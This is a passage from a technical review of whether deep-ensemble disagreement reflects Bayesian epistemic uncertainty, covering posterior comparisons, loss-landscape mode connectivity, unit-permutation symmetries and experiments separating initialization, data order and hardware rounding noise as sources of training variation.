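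The reference is itself uncertain, because the chains explored different regions of weight space, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no check can prove that a sampler has found all the important regions. However, the chains gave similar predictions, and a standard check found no concerning differences between them for 91% of the predicted probabilities.

Matching this posterior more closely is also not always an improvement. The reference was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images (89.6% against 88.5%) but less accurate on corrupted images (70.9% against 77.0%). The posterior depends on the prior over the weights, which here was a simple bell curve chosen for convenience, so an ensemble could depart from the posterior and still better represent the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

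Later work used the same sampling runs to look for closer approximations. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) adds randomness within each member, for example by switching off random units, and reports that this approximates the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in a number of settings. This suggests that plain ensembles miss some of the variation around each mode. That variation may matter little for inputs like the training data, since *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that large plain ensembles predict at least as well as ensembles of Bayesian networks on such inputs.

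### Which solutions separate training runs find

Comparisons with samples show how close an ensemble came in one experiment, but a theorem can identify the distribution that its members come from. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, treat training as a search for a distribution $Q$ over weights that minimizes

$$L(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(w)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

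Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ departs from a fixed distribution $P$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the data and $\lambda=1$, the only minimizer is the exact posterior with prior $P$. A plain ensemble corresponds to $\lambda=0$, which removes the divergence term, so only the members' different starting points keep them spread out.

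Wild and colleagues prove that after enough training, each ensemble member sits at a minimum of the loss, and that the probability of reaching a given minimum equals the probability that the starting weights fall in its basin. The posterior probability of a region instead depends on how well its networks fit the data, how plausible they are under the prior and how much volume the region occupies.

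Suppose a loss has two minima, and networks at the first predict 0 for some input while networks at the second predict 1. If the posterior puts 90% of its probability around the first minimum, the posterior variance of the prediction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If only 30% of random initializations lead to the first minimum, the disagreement of a large ensemble, measured as variance, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A different initialization scheme that led to each minimum equally often would raise the disagreement to 0.25 without any change to the data.

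The proof assumes that the minima are separate points, but the minima of real networks usually form continuous families. Wild and colleagues say the dependence on initialization remains, and conclude that a deep ensemble isn't Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word."

In theory, if each training update also includes a pull from the prior and random noise of the right size, every ensemble member eventually becomes a draw from the posterior. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with this method, and with a version in which members also repel one another, on eight regression datasets. The plain ensemble had the best average score on three datasets, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two.

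They explain why no method did best with an artificial loss that has 2,000 minima. Of 20 members, 16 ended up alone in a minimum. The noise moved each member around within its minimum but not to another one. So in any realistic time, a method that would converge to the posterior given unlimited time can depend on its starting points almost as much as a plain ensemble does. The comparison on regression datasets scored predictions, so it doesn't show whether the added noise made disagreement a more accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

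### Making the members repel one another

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, replace the noise with a force that pushes members apart. In the idealized version, each member moves according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\nabla\log p(w\mid D)-\nabla\log\rho(w),$$

where $\rho$ is the density of members at $w$. The first term pulls a member toward high posterior probability, and the second pushes it away from crowded regions. The two cancel everywhere when $\rho$ equals the posterior.

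In the earlier problem of estimating one unknown number, the posterior variance after one measurement is 0.5, but all members of a plain ensemble converge to the same estimate. In an ensemble with repulsion, a member at distance $d$ from the center is pulled toward the center with strength $d/0.5=2d$. If the members follow a normal distribution with variance 0.1, the repulsion pushes that member outward with strength $d/0.1=10d$, so the members spread out until their variance reaches 0.5.

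In practice, the algorithm has to estimate $\rho$ from the members themselves. Convergence to the posterior is guaranteed only as the number of members goes to infinity, whereas ensembles usually have five. The repulsive method of Wild and colleagues has a similar guarantee, but its repulsion comes from an extra penalty in $L(Q)$, so the members converge to the minimizer of the new objective instead of the standard posterior.

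The algorithm also needs a measure of how close two networks are. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so pushing their weights apart may not make them disagree. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried a second version that compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, this version came close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result. Plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were both too confident in the gap between the clusters.

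Wilson and Izmailov had found that a plain ensemble did well in such gaps. Both results come from small artificial problems, so neither supports a general claim that ensembles are right or wrong between clusters. Together they suggest that a plain ensemble's uncertainty there depends on the problem and how the ensemble is trained.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out exactly how much freedom the weights can have when the function is fixed. Consider a network with one hidden unit that computes $\max(0,x)$, with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. A network with two hidden units can compute the same function by giving both weights of the first unit the value $\sqrt c$ and both weights of the second the value $\sqrt{1-c}$:

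$$\sqrt c\,\max(0,\sqrt c\,x)+\sqrt{1-c}\,\max(0,\sqrt{1-c}\,x)=\max(0,x).$$

This holds for every $c$ between 0 and 1. The sum of the squared weights is always 2, so weight decay doesn't favor any split. Even with unlimited data, the posterior for $c$ stays spread over the whole interval, and in this example Rügamer's formula makes every value equally likely. All of these networks make the same predictions, so none of this uncertainty shows up as disagreement between them.

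Rügamer confirmed the pattern in simulations with up to 16,384 examples. In networks with no spare units, the uncertainty in the predictions vanished as data accumulated, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant because the hidden units could still be swapped. This weight uncertainty matters for methods that use the weights directly, such as those that decide which weights to protect while a network learns a new task. Disagreement leaves it out, which is appropriate when the only goal is to judge how far to trust a prediction.

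In the same analysis, an ensemble does match the posterior when the network has exactly the right number of hidden units and unlimited data. The posterior then divides its probability equally among all orderings of those units, and so does the ensemble. But they match only because no uncertainty about predictions remains, since all the orderings compute the same function.

Better agreement with the posterior on a small problem doesn't guarantee better results on images. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and scored how well they separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. One form of repulsion between the members' outputs raised the score based on disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758. But it lowered the score based on the entropy of the average prediction from 0.843 to 0.791, and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%. The experiment had no reference posterior, so we can't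 tell from these scores which ensemble was closer to the posterior.

### A prior learned from the data

A plain ensemble is exactly Bayesian in one sense, which Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) describe in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. They use empirical Bayes, which learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to $M$ trained networks and none to any others, and all $M$ fit the training data equally well. Bayes' rule then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian average. They prove that if the prior can take any form, the priors that make the training data most probable are exactly those that put all their probability on the best-fitting networks.

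The proof is correct, but it does little to justify disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge. It applies equally to any selection of best-fitting networks, including $M$ copies of one network, whose disagreement is zero. The learned prior assigns zero probability to every network outside the selection, so the posterior has no uncertainty about anything on which the selected networks agree. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues themselves describe this prior as particularly strong.

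### When more data cannot help

So far, the exact posterior has been the standard for judging ensemble disagreement. Young argues that even with an exact posterior, the two usual accounts of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other.

Suppose an input $X$ can be 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss has set a hidden bit $J$. All the training data have $X=0$, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to $J$. At $X=1$ the label always equals $J$, and the task is to predict that label.

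The best available prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information between the label and $J$ is also 0.693 nats. Another million examples at $X=0$ would not change this uncertainty because they contain no information about $J$, but a single label at $X=1$ would reveal $J$ and remove it.

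According to the mutual-information measure, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. But a widespread definition says that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data can remove, and by that definition none of this uncertainty is epistemic. It would then have to be aleatoric, yet the measure puts the aleatoric part at zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. The proposed solution divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

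The contradiction disappears if epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty that suitable data can reduce, whether or not the data come from the same source. Young accepts this but points out that common practice relies on the narrower definition. Researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, and some systems respond to high values by collecting more data from the usual source. The criticism is fair for those uses, but it has less force where researchers can label the uncertain input itself, as when a chemist runs a quantum-mechanical calculation on the arrangement of atoms that the networks disagree about.

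The example is extreme, but its practical consequence can hold even with some data at $X=1$. In the noisier version from the first section, where $J$ sets the probability of a label of 1 at either 0.9 or 0.1, one label at $X=1$ would lower the mutual information from 0.368 nats to 0.146 on average. If only one training example in 10,000 comes from $X=1$, Young's bound implies that the mutual information still averages at least 0.092 nats after 7,800 examples.

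More data can even increase the correct value. Young shows that an observation $Z$ reduces the mutual information between $J$ and the target label $Y$ by an average of

$$I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y,D).$$

The first term is the information $Z$ provides about $J$ given the existing data, and the second is the information it would provide if the target label were also known. When data from the usual source provide no information about $J$, the first term is zero and the difference can't be positive. In a simulation, two explanations matched within the range of the training data but differed outside it. At a query just outside that range, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 nats with 32. So a measure that doesn't fall as data accumulate may be correct, unless the data are relevant to the query.

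### Members that have already hedged

Young uses the same construction in a collapse theorem to argue against ensembles. The theorem assumes that a single predictor has the lowest expected loss, that the networks can represent it, and that longer training brings every member closer to it, whatever the random seed. The members therefore become identical, and any reasonable measure of their disagreement falls to zero. The true mutual information does not change, because it depends only on the problem.

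This is what happened in the experiment from the first section, where disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Each network received twelve coin flips from $X=0$ and predicted the label at $X=1$. Every training batch held 256 new tasks, each with its own hidden bit. In an ensemble of posterior samples, half the members would have predicted a probability near 0.9 and half near 0.1.

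The trained networks all predicted the average of those two values instead, which has the lowest loss when the hidden bit changes from task to task. Each member had already done the Bayesian averaging internally, so uncertainty about $J$ did not make the members disagree. The theorem raises a serious concern about predictors that learn across many tasks, such as prior-fitted networks, which train on many simulated datasets to make Bayesian predictions for a new dataset directly. An ensemble of such networks can disagree very little even when the data leave much unknown.

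The theorem doesn't cover the usual deep ensemble, which trains once on one dataset. If that dataset has no labels at $X=1$, no term in the loss moves the members' predictions there toward 0.5. The simplest possible model for the original, noiseless problem has a separate adjustable number $z$ for each value of $X$ and predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training at $X=0$ never changes the number for $X=1$, so each member keeps its random starting value there. The correct mutual information at $X=1$ is 0.693 nats, but a large ensemble's mutual information depends on the spread of the starting values. If their standard deviation is 0.1, all members predict close to 0.5 and the mutual information is about 0.001 nats. If it is 10, most members predict close to 0 or 1 and the mutual information is about 0.56 nats.

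This ensemble's disagreement at $X=1$ correctly doesn't fall when more coin flips arrive at $X=0$, but the size of the disagreement depends on the starting scale, as it did for linear models. Weight decay would remove the disagreement by shrinking the number for $X=1$ to zero in every member, so every member would predict 0.5, as in Young's ensemble.

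## What measurements of the loss landscape show about trained networks

A network's loss landscape is its training loss as a function of its weights. If the network had only two weights, the landscape would be a surface, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. Because the landscape isn't convex, runs from different starting points can end at different low points.

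A model with one weight shows how this can produce disagreement. Suppose the model predicts $f(x)=w^2+w(x-1)$ and is trained on one example, with input 1 and label 1. Its squared error is $(w^2-1)^2$, which is zero at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ and rises to 1 between them. A training run that starts with a positive weight ends at $w=1$ and computes $f(x)=x$, while one that starts with a negative weight ends at $w=-1$ and computes $f(x)=2-x$. The two functions agree at the training input, but at input 3 they predict 3 and $-1$.

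### Comparing networks within and between training runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for the same pattern in real networks. They hypothesized that random starts lead to different modes, by which they mean different functions, while popular Bayesian approximations stay within one mode. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A small one reached 64% test accuracy after 10 epochs (passes through the data), a medium one 71% after 40, and a 20-layer residual network 90% after 200. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes.

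"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares networks by their weights and their predictions. The cosine similarity of two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Prediction disagreement is the share of images to which two networks give different labels. Snapshots from the later part of one training run had largely similar weights and predictions. Networks from separate runs had weights almost at right angles, and their predictions differed much more.

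Fort and colleagues also tried four ways of generating variants of a single trained network:

- moving its weights in random directions
- switching off random units, known as dropout
- drawing each weight independently from a bell curve fitted to its recent values during training
- drawing all the weights together from a bell curve that covers only the few directions in which they had varied most

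Some of these variants had quite different weights from the original network, but their predictions stayed close to the original's and did not overlap with those of other runs.

A raw count of differing labels favors bad networks, because a network that makes more mistakes has more chances to differ. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate of the sampled network and plotted the result against its accuracy. They also worked out limits for this plot. If two networks with accuracies $a^*$ and $a$ make independent mistakes on $C$ classes, they disagree on a fraction

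$$d=a^*(1-a)+a(1-a^*)+(1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the images. The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the last covers images that both get wrong in different ways. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images, a normalized diversity of 1.89. The lower limit comes from changing one network's labels at random. Cutting its accuracy from 90% to 80% this way changes 11.25% of the labels, for a normalized diversity of only 0.56.

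Separate runs combined diversity and accuracy better than any of the four sampling methods, and the gap widened with harder datasets and stronger networks. However, even separate runs fell short of the upper limit, so their mistakes were not independent.

The methods also differed on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and measured a divergence proportional to the mutual information from the first section. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, 0.155 for random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two kinds of bell curve. Sampling around each ensemble member further improved the ensemble's predictions, which suggests that a plain ensemble misses some useful variation near each solution.

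Cyclical Monte Carlo sampling is a harder test because it is designed to visit several modes. It repeatedly raises the learning rate during a single run to leave one region, then lowers it to settle in another. Fort and colleagues used this method to train an 18-layer residual network from three random starts, running three 50-epoch cycles from each. Networks from different cycles of the same run were significantly less diverse than networks from separate runs, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues suggest that the shared starting point is responsible. They had no reference posterior, so the ensemble's extra diversity could mean either that it covers the posterior better or that it spreads too widely.

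More recent measurements also show that separate training runs produce different networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four-member ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits. Members of the deep ensemble had dissimilar weights and disagreed substantially on familiar and unfamiliar images. Members of BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights, were almost identical.

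### Low-loss paths between solutions

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still explain these differences in the usual way, as the result of separate modes with high-loss barriers between them. The barriers do exist along straight lines. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues tested networks at points along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% in the middle of the line, no better than guessing among ten classes. For a wide residual network, it reached 66%.

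But a path can usually avoid the barrier. Garipov and colleagues joined the two networks by a path with a single bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and adjusted the bend to lower the loss there. Loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting paths.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found such paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks between two solutions, moved each network at right angles to the chain to reduce its loss, and kept the networks spread out along the chain. For a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average test error was 4.9% at the solutions and 5.1% at the worst points on the paths between them. They concluded that the solutions are better seen as points in one connected low-loss region than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

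A connected low-loss region can still contain many different functions. Garipov and colleagues paired the network at one end of a low-loss path with another network on the same path and averaged their predictions. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was about 10% of the way along. By 40%, the pair did as well as the averaged predictions of the two separately trained networks at the ends. Fort and colleagues also found that predictions changed along a low-loss path while accuracy barely changed. The training data are therefore consistent with a continuous range of functions, and an ensemble includes only a few of them.

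Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary training rarely explores the middle of these paths. They found that the low-loss valley is narrower and has steeper sides there. Training on small random batches adds noise to the weight updates, which pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley. When the researchers started networks partway along a path and confined training to it, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way.

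A Bayesian posterior would also tend to favor the wider parts, because they contain more volume. But this does not mean that training samples from the posterior, since the drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, which are unrelated to how plausible a function is.

### Reordering the hidden units

The landscape also contains a huge number of copies of every solution. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, about $10^{1166}$. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings for a 50-layer residual network at $10^{55109}$.

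These copies can create a barrier between networks that never disagree. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x)=2\max(0,x)+3\max(0,-x).$$

The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has weights of $-1$ and 3. A copy with the units in the opposite order makes identical predictions. Halfway between the two sets of weights, however, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. *REPAIR* (2022) documents a related effect in real networks, where averaging two networks' weights leaves units in the deeper layers barely responding to changes in the input.

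Draxler and colleagues use a similar swap to explain why larger networks have low-loss paths. With a spare third unit, the two units can exchange functions gradually. The spare takes on the second unit's function, the second unit takes on the first one's function, and the first unit then replaces the spare. At each stage, the unit that is changing has no effect on the next layer, so the loss never has to rise.

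Weight similarity is also limited as evidence because reordering the units of a large network can leave its new weights almost orthogonal to the old ones without changing any prediction. Of the two measurements by Fort and colleagues, therefore, only the one on predictions shows that separate runs find different functions. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that weight similarity is a poor guide to barriers too. Some simple networks with almost orthogonal weights had no barrier between them, while some deeper networks with similar weights did.

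Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that essentially all the barriers between wide networks come from the order of their units, so that reordering the units of one trained network could remove the barrier on a straight line to another. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by repeatedly going through the layers and reordering each layer's units to best match the other network's weights. The barrier disappeared for networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it shrank by 67%. Barriers remained between narrower networks and between networks early in training. These failures don't refute the conjecture, since there are far too many orderings to check, but Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that reordering is only part of the explanation.

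*BUMP* (2026) reports that this result was first demonstrated for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, in 2025, using a broader class of symmetries than reordering. However, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) finds that merging networks with Ainsworth's method reduces performance much more than the original experiments indicated.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks may not need reordering. Averaging the weights of two residual networks 32 times wider than usual lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points, and the loss barrier almost vanished once they also rescaled the merged network's confidence. The merged network behaved much like an ensemble of the original two, so two networks can be joined by a straight low-loss line without computing the same function.

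Even if the conjecture is right, an aligned ensemble disagrees exactly as much as before, because reordering a member's hidden units changes none of its predictions. The reordered copies don't distort a Bayesian average either, because they all have equal weight in the posterior. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) also report, in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, that ensembles reach modes that differ in function. The conjecture does challenge the idea that members must lie in separate basins to disagree.

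### Ensembles within one basin

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) first tested whether they could move an existing five-member ensemble into one basin by reordering the networks' units. They mixed the weights of all five networks in random proportions and compared the mixtures' accuracy with that of the members. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures were 71.7 percentage points less accurate before alignment and 14.6 points less accurate after the best alignment they tried. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank only from 68.2 to 41.0 points. Aligning a whole ensemble is evidently harder than aligning a pair of networks.

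They then built ensembles whose members stay in one basin from the start. They trained a single network for 40 epochs, made five copies, and continued training each copy with a different data order. In a second version, each copy also learned to imitate the predictions of a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble (distillation). The table gives accuracies for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-100.

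| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.7 points |
| Shared start, one basin | 73.5% | 75.9% | 2.4 points |
| Shared start with distillation, one basin | 75.3% | 77.6% | 2.2 points |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity to nearly match an ordinary ensemble. The accuracies are close, but the last column suggests that much of the improvement came from better individual members. Distillation improved the members without increasing the gain from averaging. When they added distillation to separate runs, averaging still gained 3.2 points. Separate runs therefore seem to supply variation that networks in one basin lack, even if some of it exists there in principle.

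### From different solutions to missing knowledge

These measurements explain well why averaging the networks' predictions helps. Separate runs produce networks of similar accuracy that make partly different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel. It is less clear that the amount of disagreement reflects how much the data leave unknown.

In the first two rows of the table, disagreement does not track missing knowledge. The two ensembles learned from the same images, and their members were almost equally accurate, but averaging helped about half as much when the members shared their first 40 epochs. Lion and colleagues also measured disagreement directly and found that it fell as the shared period grew. The missing knowledge did not change, so at most one of these amounts of disagreement can be right. The plot of diversity against accuracy cannot identify the right amount, because more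 diversity at a given accuracy counts as better on that plot, regardless of how much the data justify.

The measurements also do not show that ensemble members occur in proportion to their plausibility. Fort and colleagues established that separate training runs reach different functions, but not how probable each function is under a posterior. Wild and colleagues proved that the initialization scheme also affects how often runs reach each function.

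Which images two networks disagree on also matters. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show a kind of object that was rare in training. One pair of networks disagrees on 90 of those 100 images, and another pair disagrees on 90 of the familiar ones. Both pairs disagree on 9% of the test set, but only the first pair's disagreement is a useful guide to missing data. The main comparisons by Fort and colleagues average disagreement over whole test sets, so they would not distinguish the two pairs. The house-number results use unfamiliar images, but they rank methods of building an ensemble, not individual inputs. The experiments also didn't vary the size of each dataset's training set, so they can't show whether disagreement falls as data accumulate.

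Disagreement can miss errors that networks share. Draxler and colleagues measured shared errors directly and report that the sets of misclassified images at two solutions overlapped by up to 70%. If two networks each misclassified 8% of images independently, they would share only about 8% of their mistakes. Some of the shared mistakes may be on ambiguous images, and two networks can give the same image different wrong labels.

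Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of one starting network on different portions of the data and counted how often two copies gave the same wrong label. Copies in the same basin of the loss landscape did so more often than copies in different basins. Larger batches and lower learning rates generally made the copies more similar and more likely to share a basin. Settings that make training more stable can therefore make an ensemble's members more likely to agree when they are wrong.

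## Experiments that separate initialization, data order and hardware noise

If a researcher fixes every random choice in a training run, a second run should produce the same network. The researcher can therefore study one source of randomness at a time by giving each source its own seed and varying one seed over many runs while holding the others constant. For example, varying only the initialization seed gives networks that start from different weights but see the same examples in the same order.

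In an appendix to their study of loss landscapes, Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Changing the initial weights made the networks' predictions differ more than changing the data order did. Data order had a larger effect at higher learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. When they repeated runs with the same initial weights and batches, the runs always produced the same function on TPU chips, but their predictions still differed on a graphics processor (GPU).

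The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A GPU splits long sums among many processors and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. The resulting errors are tiny, but surprisingly they still affect the trained network.

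### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, with 100 runs for each source. The sources were initialization, data order, data augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training pictures) and rounding noise from a GPU software library. In a final experiment, they fixed all of these and changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

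| What varied between runs | Images on which two networks disagree | Standard deviation of accuracy | Accuracy gain from averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 10.7% | 0.23 points | 1.82 points |
| Data order | 10.6% | 0.25 points | 1.81 points |
| Data augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 points | 1.83 points |
| GPU rounding | 10.5% | 0.22 points | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 0.26 points | 1.82 points |
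| One bit of one weight | 10.6% | 0.21 points | 1.82 points |

Each source of randomness alone produces about as much variation as all of them combined, and so does changing a single bit. If the sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and all of them together would produce much more variation than any one. A small language model showed the same pattern: two networks disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the initialization differed and on 17.7% when only one bit did. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any change to the weights, however small, will cause at least this much variation, because training itself is unstable.

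### How a tiny difference grows

In one pair of networks that differed by one bit at the start, test accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the two were almost equally accurate again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

The curvature of the loss helps explain this growth. If $\delta_t$ is a small difference between the weights of two runs at step $t$, and both runs use the same batches, then

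$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the matrix $H_t$ describes the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks if $\lambda$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and grows if $\lambda$ is negative or above $2/\eta$.

The one-weight model from the previous section, with loss $(w^2-1)^2$, has curvature $-4$ at $w=0$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step near that point multiplies a small difference between two runs by about 1.4. Two runs that start at 0.000001 and −0.000001 are therefore close to 1 and −1 after about 45 steps, and compute different functions.

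A linear model has a convex loss, so this kind of growth should not occur. Summers and Dinneen trained linear models on CIFAR-10 and found that changing one bit did not alter any test predictions. New initial weights caused disagreement on 0.5% of images, and all sources together caused disagreement on 5.5%. The method can therefore tell sources apart when training is stable. With one fully connected hidden layer, changing one bit caused disagreement on 23.4% of images, compared with 24.9% for all sources together.

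Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when this sensitivity occurs during training. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both with identical batches and no hardware noise. They measured the loss barrier on the straight line between the two final networks. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes produced any barrier. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable, but even combining the slower rise with a wider, shallower network did not remove the instability at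 the start.

Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then introduced randomness, accuracy varied nearly as much as before. But they kept the randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. The two teams also measured different things, and networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual images.

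The curvature equation is only a partial explanation. It predicts exponential growth if the curvature stays constant, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. Other researchers suspect that the boundaries between basins are extremely intricate. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports that when a three-layer network was trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, its final loss depended on the starting weights in a fractal pattern. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) shows in a minimal model that training can meet the conditions for "riddled" basins, where starting points that lead to one outcome lie arbitrarily close to others that lead elsewhere. If real networks have such basins, changing one bit could move a run from one basin to another.

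### Cases where the source matters

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the test with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. In short runs, multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 produced disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. Similarly, varying a single source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variation in accuracy than varying all three in one-epoch runs, but there was no clear difference in 64-epoch runs.

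This may explain why earlier studies conflict. Jordan lists one team that found, like Fort and colleagues, that initialization matters more than data order, and another that found the reverse. A low learning rate alone doesn't seem to be the reason. With a quarter of their usual learning rate, Summers and Dinneen still found almost the same disagreement from data order and initialization after 500 epochs (11.6% and 11.7%).

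Summers and Dinneen also found exceptions in simpler settings. On handwritten digits, where accuracy was above 99%, networks disagreed on 0.30% of images when only one bit was changed and on 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied together. The gap was similar for a network with one convolutional hidden layer on CIFAR-10.

Image generators are a larger exception. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained networks that turn random noise into pictures, and scored each one by how closely the statistics of 50,000 generated pictures matched those of real photographs. The standard deviation of this score was 0.438 when everything varied. Varying only the noise added during training gave 0.336, only initialization 0.294, and only data order 0.221. GPU rounding alone gave 0.047, although it changed the trained weights by about 5% to 6% of their size. So large differences in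 weights do not always lead to large differences in results. However, the score describes a whole set of pictures and could stay the same while individual pictures changed.

### Whether some runs are really better

Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 epochs each and found that nearly all of the variation in their test accuracy came from luck on particular images, not from some seeds producing better networks. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves, and the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, which Jordan estimates would fall to 0.033 points with unlimited test images.

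For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Knowing that a network got one image wrong barely helps predict its other mistakes, so the mistakes nearly average out and all the networks are about equally accurate.

Jordan connects this variation to class-wise calibration, which earlier work had found to hold approximately. This means that if 30% of runs label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. With two classes, suppose a share $q$ of runs choose class A for each image in a group, and the same share of the images belong to A. Two runs disagree on an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. A single run is wrong with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q$, which also equals $2q(1-q)$. For $q=0.3$, both probabilities are 0.42.

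Calibration therefore implies that the rate of disagreement equals the error rate. It also implies that, if real differences in quality are negligible, the variance of test accuracy on $n$ images is about the error rate divided by $2n$. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images would give a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class problems made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in standard deviation between them.

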